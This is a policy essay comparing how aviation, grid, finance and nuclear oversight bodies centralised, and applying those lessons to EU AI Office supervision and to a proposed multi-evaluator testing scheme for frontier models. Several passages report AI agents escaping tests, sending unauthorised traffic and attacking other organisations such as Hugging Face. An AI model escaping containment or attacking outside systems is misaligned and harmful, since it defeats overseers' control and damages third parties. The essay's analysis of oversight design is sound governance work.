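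FERC has recently put similar pressure on NERC over data centres, including those that train and run AI models. NERC had recorded several disturbances that data centres caused or worsened, and had its own plan for dealing with them. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to submit standards by the end of the year. FERC wanted more certainty than "NERC's own voluntary timelines" offered, as quoted in National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). NERC must also require the companies responsible for these loads to register, which will make it possible to hold them to the rules.

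*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October but still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC. The standards would apply to computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts from high-voltage lines. An AI developer that runs such a site could face binding federal rules on its electricity use before any on testing its models.

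## Europe: from cooperating national authorities to central agencies in aviation and AI

When voluntary rules failed on the American grid, Congress gave a private council the power to enforce them. In aviation, European governments instead moved powers from national regulators to an EU agency, after those regulators had worked together for more than thirty years. In AI, EU law gave the European Commission sole power over general-purpose models from the start.

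### How the Joint Aviation Authorities worked

European aviation regulators began writing common safety codes in 1970, at first only for large aeroplanes and engines. Their organisation became known as the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA). In 1990 they signed the Cyprus Arrangements, which set out how members would develop and adopt the codes.

A team of specialists from several national authorities examined each new airliner against the common code and reported to all of them. Each authority then issued its own certificate. The JAA coordinated this work but could not issue certificates itself.

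The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3922/91* (1991) wrote this division into law. "Making the technical findings" meant checking that an aircraft met the requirements, and "making the legal findings" meant issuing the certificate or licence under national law. Member states had to join the JAA and practise mutual recognition, accepting aircraft that another member had certified under the common codes without repeating the technical work. A state could still react immediately to a safety problem, but if the common rules were at fault, it had to tell the Commission and the other members what it had done and why. The difficulty was getting every state to apply the same rules.

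### Six versions of one code

The 1991 regulation recognised "national variants", requirements that a country imposed on top of a common code or instead of it. The regulation made only some codes binding, mostly those on designing, building and maintaining aircraft. Its list did not include JAR-OPS 1, the JAA's later code for how airlines operate aeroplanes. The JAA could not impose a code itself because its directives were not legally binding, as George reported for FlightGlobal in 2000.

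The European Parliament's *Civil aviation* reports that the JAR-OPS 1 code had gone through six successive versions, and that eight of the 25 states applying it had amended it to fit their national rules. An airline group with subsidiaries in two of the 25 states could easily face two sets of conditions. Of the 300 possible pairs, 164 (55 per cent) include at least one state that had made its own amendments, even before counting the differences between versions. Pilot licensing varied more, and some states' rules for private pilots did not meet the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation body.

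Turning more JAA codes into EU law was slow. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)595* (2000) says that after national experts had agreed a rule in the JAA, the EU's institutions had to process it again to allow democratic control. Interested parties used this second round to reopen questions the JAA thought it had settled. Some JAA rules also conflicted with EU law and needed redrafting.

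### What moved to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency

In 1998 ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate a treaty creating an international organisation with its own court and the power to make directly binding decisions. The Commission thought the draft was what aviation needed but doubted that it would be ratified, because some states would have had to change their constitutions and parliaments might have refused to delegate so much executive power. In June 2000 the ministers agreed to create an agency within the EU's existing institutions instead.

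The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1592/2002* (2002) set up the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on the grounds that "a single specialised expert body" should carry out certain tasks. EASA, now called the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, began work in September 2003, according to the U.S. Commercial Service's *The European Aviation Safety*.

| Task | Under the JAA | Under EASA |
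|---|---|---|
| Approving a new aircraft design | A joint team examined it and each state certified it | EASA |
| Ordering changes to an approved design for safety reasons | National authorities | EASA |
| Certifying an individual aircraft | National authorities | National authorities |
| Licensing pilots | National authorities | National authorities |

EASA took over the legal approval of designs, but much of the expertise could stay with national authorities. The Commission expected EASA to begin with joint teams made up largely of experts from those authorities, and planned for a staff of only about 150. EASA could also delegate examinations to national authorities that showed they were capable.

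EU law allowed the Commission to hand binding decisions to an agency only if rules confined the agency to technical judgement. The Commission, the European Parliament and the ministers therefore kept the power to make general rules. EASA publishes detailed technical codes, but a manufacturer may prove in another way that its aircraft is safe. Companies can appeal a refusal to a specialised board.

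In 2005 the Commission proposed extending EASA's remit to airline operations and pilot licensing. The Commission's impact study, as described by EU Monitor, compared this with copying the JAA's rules into EU law and found that a wider remit would be better for both safety and the single market. The EU adopted the extension in 2008, and the JAA closed in 2009. National authorities still issue the licences, but under common rules.

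EASA inspects national aviation authorities. According to the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF, 2020), the agency uses inspections in member states to monitor whether they apply the standards. The Commission originally planned for teams of experts to examine an authority's working methods and report to the Commission, which could then take legal action against the state. The JAA had its own teams to check that members approved manufacturers and maintenance firms consistently, but it could not take a member to court. In a document on the handover, EASA records that the coordinators of this work would all have left the JAA by the end of October 2004, and that the JAA did not intend to replace them.

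### Who supervises AI in Europe

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes AI systems, such as ChatGPT, from the general-purpose models that many of them run on, such as the GPT models. National authorities supervise most systems, while the Commission supervises the models through its AI Office. The AI Office also took part in the government institutes' joint tests.

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that includes frontier models, must also evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce its risks, protect it from cyberattacks and report serious incidents, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties began to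 apply on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market got a transition period.

The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can proceed in steps:

- It can request documents and other information from the developer.
- If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. It may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or to the source code.
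- It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Stan (2026) reported the change on 3 August in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Unlike the British institute, the AI Office also has a legal basis for demanding access to a model.

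These powers give the AI Office an executive role, but a weaker one than EASA's. A manufacturer needs EASA's approval before its new airliner can carry passengers, whereas a developer can release a model without approval from the AI Office. The AI Office can therefore prevent harm only if it learns of a danger in time.

### The AI Office's first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

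Lawyers describe the requests differently. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Act's provisions on general-purpose models let the Commission fine a developer that does not comply.

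In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not penalised either company, and its spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

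The companies may have a good legal defence. Article 2 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and the Act exempts some research. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model still in testing. A Commission official, however, said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules during a test, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

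The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers from development as well as from sale and use. If this duty covers internal tests, the Commission could fault a company's risk assessment without showing that the escaped model was on the market. But the company could reply that the duty begins only once a model is on sale. A court may have to decide, and the answer matters because some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened in tests.

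### What the Digital Omnibus moved

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Act had already given the AI Office powers over systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer. The Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of most of these systems. It also extended this role to systems built by another company in the same group and to AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

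For example, if OpenAI sold a tool for sorting job applications that ran on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI as the provider. A national authority would supervise the same kind of tool if an unrelated company built it on OpenAI's model. It would also supervise an unrelated employer that used either tool.

National authorities kept several kinds of system even where one company makes both the model and the system. These include:

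- AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
- systems for the courts
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

The preamble to the Omnibus gives several reasons for the change. The Commission already had sole responsibility for the models, so having it supervise the systems built on them would make enforcement more coherent and effective. The Commission also supervises very large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The EU wanted to avoid overlapping supervision and inconsistent interpretations. The preamble also says that delays in setting up national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

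The AI Office can inspect a system provider's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can make a company's promises binding and fine it for breaking them. To force a company to cooperate, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties.

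A national authority that suspects a breach can still send the AI Office a reasoned request to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. The Office must also notify a country's authority before restricting a system in that country's market. National officials may carry out inspections on the Office's behalf.

### Outside evaluators and other checks

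The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it in July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Developers that do not sign must show compliance another way.

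The Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own staff. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

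After release, signatories also give outside evaluators free access for research, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules and publish their findings.

Developers still choose their evaluators under the Code, which allows evaluator shopping. The AI Office does not assign evaluators, but it can ask a developer who tested a model and whether they were qualified. Its August requests covered independent evaluation, among other subjects. The Code thus keeps testing spread among several organisations, with the AI Office able to intervene if needed.

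Two advisory bodies also limit how far the AI Office works alone. One is the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state and advises on how to apply the Act. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it judges whether a code of practice covers the Act's duties, but the Board cannot veto an enforcement decision.

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio. It can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. After informing the Board, the Commission may investigate. It doesn't have to act on an alert, but ignoring one would be hard to justify if the model later caused harm. The panel met on 9 October 2026 to discuss the agents' attacks, and Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice in sending requests for information.

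### Why Europe centralised in both fields

| Reason | Aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce expertise | EASA concentrates design specialists and can borrow national ones | The AI Office needs permanent technical staff and can appoint outside experts |
| A single market | Every member state accepts one approval of a design | One body supervises a model throughout the EU |
| Uneven national enforcement | Eight of 25 states had amended JAR-OPS 1 | National supervision started late |

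The need for scarce expertise is a stronger argument for centralising in AI than in aviation. Several European countries had experienced aircraft inspectors long before EASA existed, while very few people can evaluate a frontier model. If all 27 member states tried to hire their own teams, most would probably fail. But centralising the work does not by itself provide the staff. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process.

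The single market mattered in aviation partly because of cost. The Commission wanted manufacturers to follow one procedure instead of many, and noted that their American competitors were certified for free. The European Parliament later called it an "anomaly" that aircraft could move freely through the EU while safety standards varied between countries. A general-purpose AI model crosses borders even more easily, though national restrictions are still possible. In 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month because of a dispute with the country's data protection authority.

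Evidence of uneven enforcement is much stronger for aviation than for AI, because national aviation authorities had decades to apply common codes and still diverged. The Omnibus took systems away from national AI supervisors before most of them had much of a record. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The EU therefore acted mainly on an expectation that national supervision would be inconsistent. That expectation is reasonable given the JAA's history, but nobody has tested it in AI.

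### Objections from governments and critics

In 2006, a committee of the British parliament objected to giving EASA more of the national regulator's work until the agency could handle the work it already had. Countries outside the EU also lost influence. They had taken part in the JAA's decisions on equal terms, but could take part in EASA's work only if they adopted the relevant EU law.

The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains comments from 21 member states on a draft of the Omnibus, made before the EU adopted it. Estonia asked the drafters to say which implementation problems made the changes necessary. Ireland wanted them to consider a German suggestion to give countries more time to decide who would supervise AI. These comments concerned the law's justification and timing, and did not directly oppose a stronger AI Office.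 They also support the EU's claim that national supervision was running late.

A central supervisor can also be slow. A national authority that suspects a fault in ChatGPT may wait four months to learn whether the AI Office will investigate, whereas under the 1991 aviation rules a state could react to a dangerous aircraft immediately and explain its action afterwards.

The AI Office is also less independent than EASA. The Commission wanted EASA's executive director to take safety decisions "without any political interference or national considerations". The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates with the United States on trade. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase those tensions. If the Commission delays or drops the cases, outsiders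 will find it hard to tell whether its reasons were legal, technical or diplomatic.

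## Why some bodies centralised and others did not

The EU's AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models two years after the AI Act entered into force. NASA has collected pilots' reports since 1976 but still has no power to punish anyone. The table compares these two bodies with the other cases. FINRA has its own row because the AI standards authority modelled on it does not exist yet.

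| Case | Who controls access | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Penalty | What changed its powers | Where authority lies now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers testing each other | The model's developer | The developers | The developers | None | Nothing yet | Each developer |
| Network of government institutes | Developers, sometimes under pressure from governments | Member governments | The members, for joint tests | None | A narrower remit from December 2025 | National governments and developers |
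| Incident reports to NASA | Whoever files the report | The FAA | No choice, as NASA reads every report | None from NASA, but the FAA can punish | Nothing major since 1976 | The FAA |
| Private auditors in Illinois | State law, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Up to $3 million for the developer | A state law of 2026 | Developers, with state enforcement |
| Planned AI standards authority | Its founders | Probably its founders | Undecided | Undecided | A stalled White House order | Developers |
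| FINRA | FINRA, under federal law | Member firms | FINRA | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Laws of 1938 and 1983, merger of 2007 | FINRA, under the SEC |
| INPO and WANO | Operators, as a condition of membership | Operators | INPO or WANO | Bad grades, dearer insurance, suspension | The Fukushima accident, for WANO | Operators and national regulators |
| NERC | Federal law in the United States | Electricity users | NERC and its regional entities | Over $1.5 million a day | The 2003 blackout and a law of 2005 | NERC, FERC and Canadian provinces |
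| JAA, then EASA | EU law | The EU and applicants' fees | EASA | Refusal to approve a design | An EU law of 2002 | EASA for designs, states for licences |
| EU AI Office | EU law | The EU | Developers, though the Office can appoint experts | Up to 3 per cent of turnover, or withdrawal of the model | Laws of 2024 and 2026 | The Office for models, national authorities for many systems |

FINRA, NERC, EASA and the AI Office now have an executive role, but none holds all the authority in its field. NERC, for example, can fine an American utility but does not run the grid.

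### Haas: one task leads to another

In 1958 the political scientist Ernst Haas tried to explain why European countries that had pooled control of coal and steel soon agreed to pool much more. *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) describes his idea of "spillover". A common market in coal and steel works badly if each country keeps its own transport policy, so governments that pool one come under pressure to pool the other. Business groups and trade unions that benefit start asking the new central body to do more. Its officials also broker deals that expand its role.

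Haas expected this process to produce a European political community within about twelve years. Instead, France paralysed the Community's work in 1965 and 1966, and by the mid-1970s Haas had declared his theory "obsolete". The theory regained support when European integration sped up again in the 1980s.

European aviation fits the theory well. EASA began with aircraft designs, and within five years the Commission had persuaded the EU to add airline operations and pilot licensing to its remit. The AI Office's expansion fits even better, because the EU justified giving it supervision of many AI systems on the grounds that it already supervised the models they are built on.

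Other bodies have taken on more tasks without gaining the power to give orders. WANO added emergency plans and some features of plant design to its reviews after Fukushima, but national regulators still decide whether a reactor can run. The AI institutes moved from joint tests to written guidance in under two years, but they still cannot require developers to do anything. Spillover is therefore a better explanation of why a common body's workload grows than of why it gains an executive role.

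### Michels: the staff take over from the members

Power can also shift inside an organisation, from its members to the people who work for it. In *Oligarchy*, an extract from a much older study, Michels (1966) traces how this happened in European socialist parties and trade unions.

Thousands of members cannot meet to settle every question, so they elect delegates. At first they control these delegates closely. In the early Italian farm workers' movement, a league's chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win, and every member had to sign a written authority before a representative could negotiate over wages. Some early English unions chose delegates by lot. As the work became harder, unions wanted people who understood law and could write a good letter, and they began to train and pay them. The members then saw only summary reports and could not judge what their officials did. Michels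 concluded that "organization implies the tendency to oligarchy", or rule by a few.

The cases give this theory limited support. In the 1990s FINRA's predecessor had the opposite problem, since dealers had too much influence over the body meant to police them. INPO borrows many of its technical staff from operators, so expertise returns to the members. Size also matters, because the ten members of the institutes' network can discuss a question around one table, which a party of ten thousand could not.

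NERC came closest to what Michels described when its board forced another vote on a standard that companies had rejected. But the board acted under pressure from its federal regulator, so its officials had not escaped all control.

His argument about expertise is a warning for AI. If a national institute stops running its own tests because a common laboratory runs better ones, the institute may within a few years have nobody who can tell whether the laboratory's reports are right.

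### Principals and agents

In principal-agent theory, a principal such as a legislature gives a job to an agent and then has to make sure the agent does what it wanted. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, lists four reasons for governments to delegate. An agent can:

- check whether each government keeps its promises
- settle questions that an agreement left open
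- write rules that are too technical for governments, or that governments might bend to favour their own companies
- decide which proposals come up for a vote.

Principals can limit an agent in advance by restricting its legal powers and procedures. Later they can inspect its work regularly or wait for complaints and lawsuits to reveal a problem. They can also cut its budget, replace its leaders or change its mandate. All this takes effort, and an agent has more freedom when its principals disagree. If ten governments share an agent and need seven votes to overrule it, the agent can ignore six of them as long as the other four like what it is doing.

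*The Politics of ‘Eurocratic’ Structure and the New European Agencies* (Kelemen, 2002) shows how this bargaining shaped the agencies the EU created in the early 1990s. The Commission needed more capacity to regulate the single market, but the member states and the European Parliament strictly limited its staff, so the Commission proposed specialised agencies instead. The member states agreed, but kept the agencies' powers narrow and put their own appointees on the management boards. Kelemen adds that opponents of regulation who help design an agency try to give it a weak structure and a vague mandate.

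This theory fits the transfers of power better than the other two. Congress wanted someone to police stock dealers and the grid, so it used private bodies that already had the staff and put a federal regulator over each. The FAA wanted reports that pilots would not send to it, so it paid NASA to collect them. The theory is worse at predicting when a legislature will act. The US Senate passed a bill on binding grid standards in 2000, but Congress did not enact a law until two years after the 2003 blackout.

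### Did any body seize its power?

No coordinating body gave itself an executive role. Legislatures gave FINRA's predecessor, NERC, EASA and the AI Office their powers of command, and INPO has limited authority over operators because they consent to it. The Commerce Department came closest to taking such a role for itself when it used export law against Anthropic, but it was already a government department with powers of its own.

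The distinction is imperfect, because a body can campaign for the powers it later receives. NERC, for example, had wanted a law to make its standards binding since the 1990s.

Of these grants of power, only NERC's followed a disaster. Congress acted in 1938 because a voluntary association could not bind the dealers who ignored it, and the EU created EASA because countries applied common aviation codes differently. The AI Office received its powers before there was much of a record to judge.

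Some disasters have led to bodies without powers of command. An air crash led to NASA's reporting system, and the Three Mile Island accident led to INPO. Kelemen describes how the EU set up a food safety authority after the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis to assess risks and advise on them. A government could likewise respond to an AI accident by creating an advisory body.

Sometimes the new powers go to a different body instead of the coordinating one. The EU replaced the JAA with EASA rather than giving the JAA more powers. Levi-Faur calls this replacement of networks by agencies "agencification", and notes that agencies also create and control their own networks. Rosenbacke and colleagues give an older example from banking. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members and could expel them. Supervision under statute later replaced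 the clearing house's. The network of AI institutes could be replaced in the same way without ever gaining any power.

### Which conditions keep authority divided?

People who favour divided authority suggest various conditions for preserving it. The cases give mixed evidence on most of them.

| Condition | Cases in favour | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| Members can run their own tests | EASA | JAA |
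| The common body has several sources of funds | INPO | FINRA, NERC, NASA |
| Developers do not choose their evaluators | INPO | FINRA, NERC |
| Testing is separate from penalties | NASA, INPO | The American AI institute |
| Methods and results are open | Network of institutes | INPO |
| Mandates expire | None | None |
| Members can leave | Network of institutes | FINRA's predecessor |
| An outside regulator or court can step in | NASA, INPO | FINRA, JAA |

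Nine cases are too few to establish why some bodies centralised and others did not, since eight conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in 256 ways. Most of the AI arrangements are also less than three years old, and EASA and the AI Office are not fully independent examples because both came from the same EU institutions.

National aviation authorities had skilled inspectors but still lost the power to approve designs. They kept much of the work because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) needed their expertise. Members' own capacity may therefore limit how much work a central body does without preventing it from taking the final decision.

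Funding from many sources protects a common body from pressure by any one payer, but it does not limit the body's power over its members. FINRA and NERC draw their income from many payers, which makes them harder to defy. NASA's reporting system has stayed out of enforcement even though the FAA alone pays for it.

The pollution experiment in Gujarat is good evidence that auditors are more honest when companies do not choose them. But whoever assigns the auditors gains power. FINRA and NERC both decide who inspects a company, and both can punish it. Assigning auditors by lottery would leave the organiser with less discretion.

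Keeping testing separate from penalties makes people more willing to talk to the tester, but it does not restrain whoever can impose the penalties. In June 2026, for example, the US government's AI institute could not restrict Claude Fable 5, but another part of the same department could, without consulting the institute.

INPO has kept its grades secret since it began, yet it has remained mainly a peer body. Openness is more useful for detecting favouritism. Economists could expose the Nasdaq dealers only because share prices were public.

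None of the cases tests a mandate that expires. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, suggest such "sunset clauses" as one way to keep an institution from becoming rigid. Legislators might avoid them because, on Kelemen's account, the people who create an agency worry that their opponents will later win power and dismantle it, and an expiry date would make that easier.

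A right to leave protects members from a bad common body, but the members who leave may be the ones most in need of supervision. If too many risky companies leave, the result can be more central power. Congress, for example, made membership of the stock dealers' association compulsory after the SEC had spent years supervising the dealers that stayed outside it.

An outside regulator with enforcement powers seems to help where peer review lacks force. INPO never needed the power to close a plant, because the NRC had it. Before 2005 the American grid had no regulator that could enforce reliability standards, and Congress gave NERC the power to impose fines. Having such a regulator did not keep bodies separate where the complaint was about inconsistent rules or duplicated inspections. A central agency replaced the JAA even though every member had a national regulator with legal powers, and the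 SEC's supervision did not stop the merger that formed FINRA.

The outside backstop and the separation of testing from penalties are the conditions with the best support, but the evidence for both comes from the same two cases, NASA and INPO. Both bodies worked alongside a regulator that could punish, so it is impossible to tell which condition mattered more.

### A design for four developers and three evaluators

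Suppose four developers each release two frontier models a year. Three evaluators can each test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. For each model, two evaluators chosen at random run the tests and the third stays in reserve.

| Function | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Setting methods | A committee of evaluators and a government institute, which agrees a minimum set of tests |
| Running tests | The two evaluators, which also add tests of their own |
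| Approving evaluators | An accreditation office, which also draws the lots |
| Pooling reports | A clearing house that cannot punish anyone |
| Deciding on release | The developer, unless a regulator orders a temporary hold |
| Imposing penalties | A court, at the regulator's request |

The evaluators would carry out 16 evaluations a year. At 20 business days per evaluation, each evaluator would be occupied for about 107 days, leaving time for disputes and for developing new tests. The scheme would cost $40 million a year, with each developer paying $7.5 million into a common fund and the government adding $10 million. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a pooled fund under an independent body, so that no laboratory pays the people who scrutinise it.

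Developer A submits a model 30 business days before its planned release, and Evaluators 1 and 2 are chosen by lot. Before they get access, both register their tasks, their settings and the threshold for a dangerous result, which is the model completing more than five of 20 simulated attacks on company networks. Evaluator 1 reports that the model completed four. Evaluator 2, using the same tasks with different software, reports nine. Developer A says that Evaluator 2's software gave the model hints.

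Evaluator 3 then has five business days to rerun the disputed tasks on the same version of the model. It finds that A is partly right. The software gave hints on three of the nine tasks, and the model fails those tasks without the hints. But Evaluator 1 had stopped some attempts too early, and with more time the model completes two more tasks. Both corrected scores are six out of 20, which is over the limit. The clearing house publishes the three reports without the details of the attacks.

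A can now add safeguards and ask for another test. If it announces a release anyway, the regulator, but not the evaluators, can order a hold of ten business days, which only the court can extend. The regulator cannot change the score. The hold follows Rosenbacke and colleagues' suggestion of a short emergency stop that only a separate body can extend, with a fast appeal. They also want a supervisor to record its decisions not to act. Three of them work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the idea.

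If two evaluators each have an independent 40 per cent chance of missing a flaw, as in the earlier example, the chance that both miss it is 16 per cent.

If the scheme rests on a contract, D could leave to avoid waiting 30 business days before each release. The fund would lose almost 19 per cent of its income, which it could probably survive. More seriously, nobody outside D would test its new models before release. If D then released a dangerous model, careful testing of the other three developers' models would not prevent the harm. D could also launch about six weeks sooner than under the scheme, which would give its competitors a reason to leave too.

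Cloud providers, insurers and large customers could refuse to deal with a developer outside the scheme. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect such pressure to keep willing developers in the scheme but not unwilling ones, and they conclude that lasting oversight needs a statute. A statute would keep a developer in the scheme for as long as it wanted to sell models in the country that passed the statute, but could not stop it from releasing them elsewhere.

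The design can also fail while all four developers remain in it. Suppose Evaluator 1 owns the only computers powerful enough to run the tests. Evaluators 2 and 3 would have to use its machines and software in whatever time it can spare, and might make the same mistakes as Evaluator 1. If the three evaluators' results became perfectly correlated, the chance of missing the flaw would return to 40 per cent, although the scheme would still appear to have three evaluators. Evaluator 3 also could not settle the dispute over A's model independently, because it would need Evaluator 1's permission to check Evaluator 1's work.

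A shared computing facility with guaranteed time for each evaluator would remove most of this dependence. Its operator should not be an evaluator, and the evaluators would need a second supplier in case the facility broke down or its operator fell out with them.

### The case for a single authority

Suppose a model already on the market is helping criminals shut down hospitals. A single authority with its own testers, a right to see the developer's records and the power to stop the model could confirm the danger and act within hours. In the divided design, an evaluator has to tell the clearing house, which has to alert the regulator, which may want a second opinion. A message can get lost at any step, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal did.

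A divided arrangement could match this speed only if one official, on call at all hours, could stop a model first and justify the decision afterwards. The emergency power would therefore have to be central, although a different body could review its use. A single organisation can also be slow. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but that the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

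An authority that can act quickly may still take a long time to create, particularly if many countries must agree on it. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. Such delays are a reason not to wait for a world authority, but a weaker objection to a national one.

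The argument for centralising to protect secrets is harder to rebut. Every organisation that holds a model's weights or the results of a biological weapons test is another place they could be stolen from. If five bodies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10 per cent. A single authority with the same security would have a 2 per cent chance, though a leak there might expose everything.

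Separate evaluators could reduce this risk by working on the developer's secure machines and taking away only their scores and notes. The clearing house would receive a summary, and the most dangerous details would go only to officials who needed them. If evaluators had to keep copies of the weights, a single secure site would be safer.

Machine learning specialists are also scarce, and Cihon and colleagues point out that separate organisations have to compete for them. If a country had 12 people who could properly test a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, a single authority could assign all of them to the most worrying model. Three separate evaluators might have only four each, too few to do the work well.

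Evaluators could lend each other staff, as nuclear operators do through INPO. This would be enough if each evaluator still had the people to run a credible test alone. If a country has only one competent team for a particular danger, splitting it would create only the appearance of independent checks. It would be better to admit that there is one team, let outsiders inspect its methods, and train a second.

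It is less clear whether a single authority would be easier for developers to influence. Harré argues that several bodies with the power to block a decision are harder to manipulate than one, though he offers this only as an idea for future research. Cihon and colleagues agree that a single body gives lobbyists one target, but they point out that powerful organisations can afford to send people to every meeting of every body, while smaller ones cannot. This is a serious concern when a few developers are very rich and the handful of evaluators are small.

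Finally, a single authority would make it clear whom to hold responsible. After a disaster, a parliament could summon its head and ask why the model was on sale, and the head could not blame a separate tester or regulator. A single authority would also be less likely to pursue conflicting aims. Cihon and colleagues describe how the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which created a problem for climate policy because they are potent greenhouse gases.

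Clear responsibility does not ensure that an authority will act. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concern about the bank for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A divided arrangement could make responsibility nearly as clear by naming one official for each function and recording when that official declined to act. The law would also have to give one of these officials the final power to stop a model.
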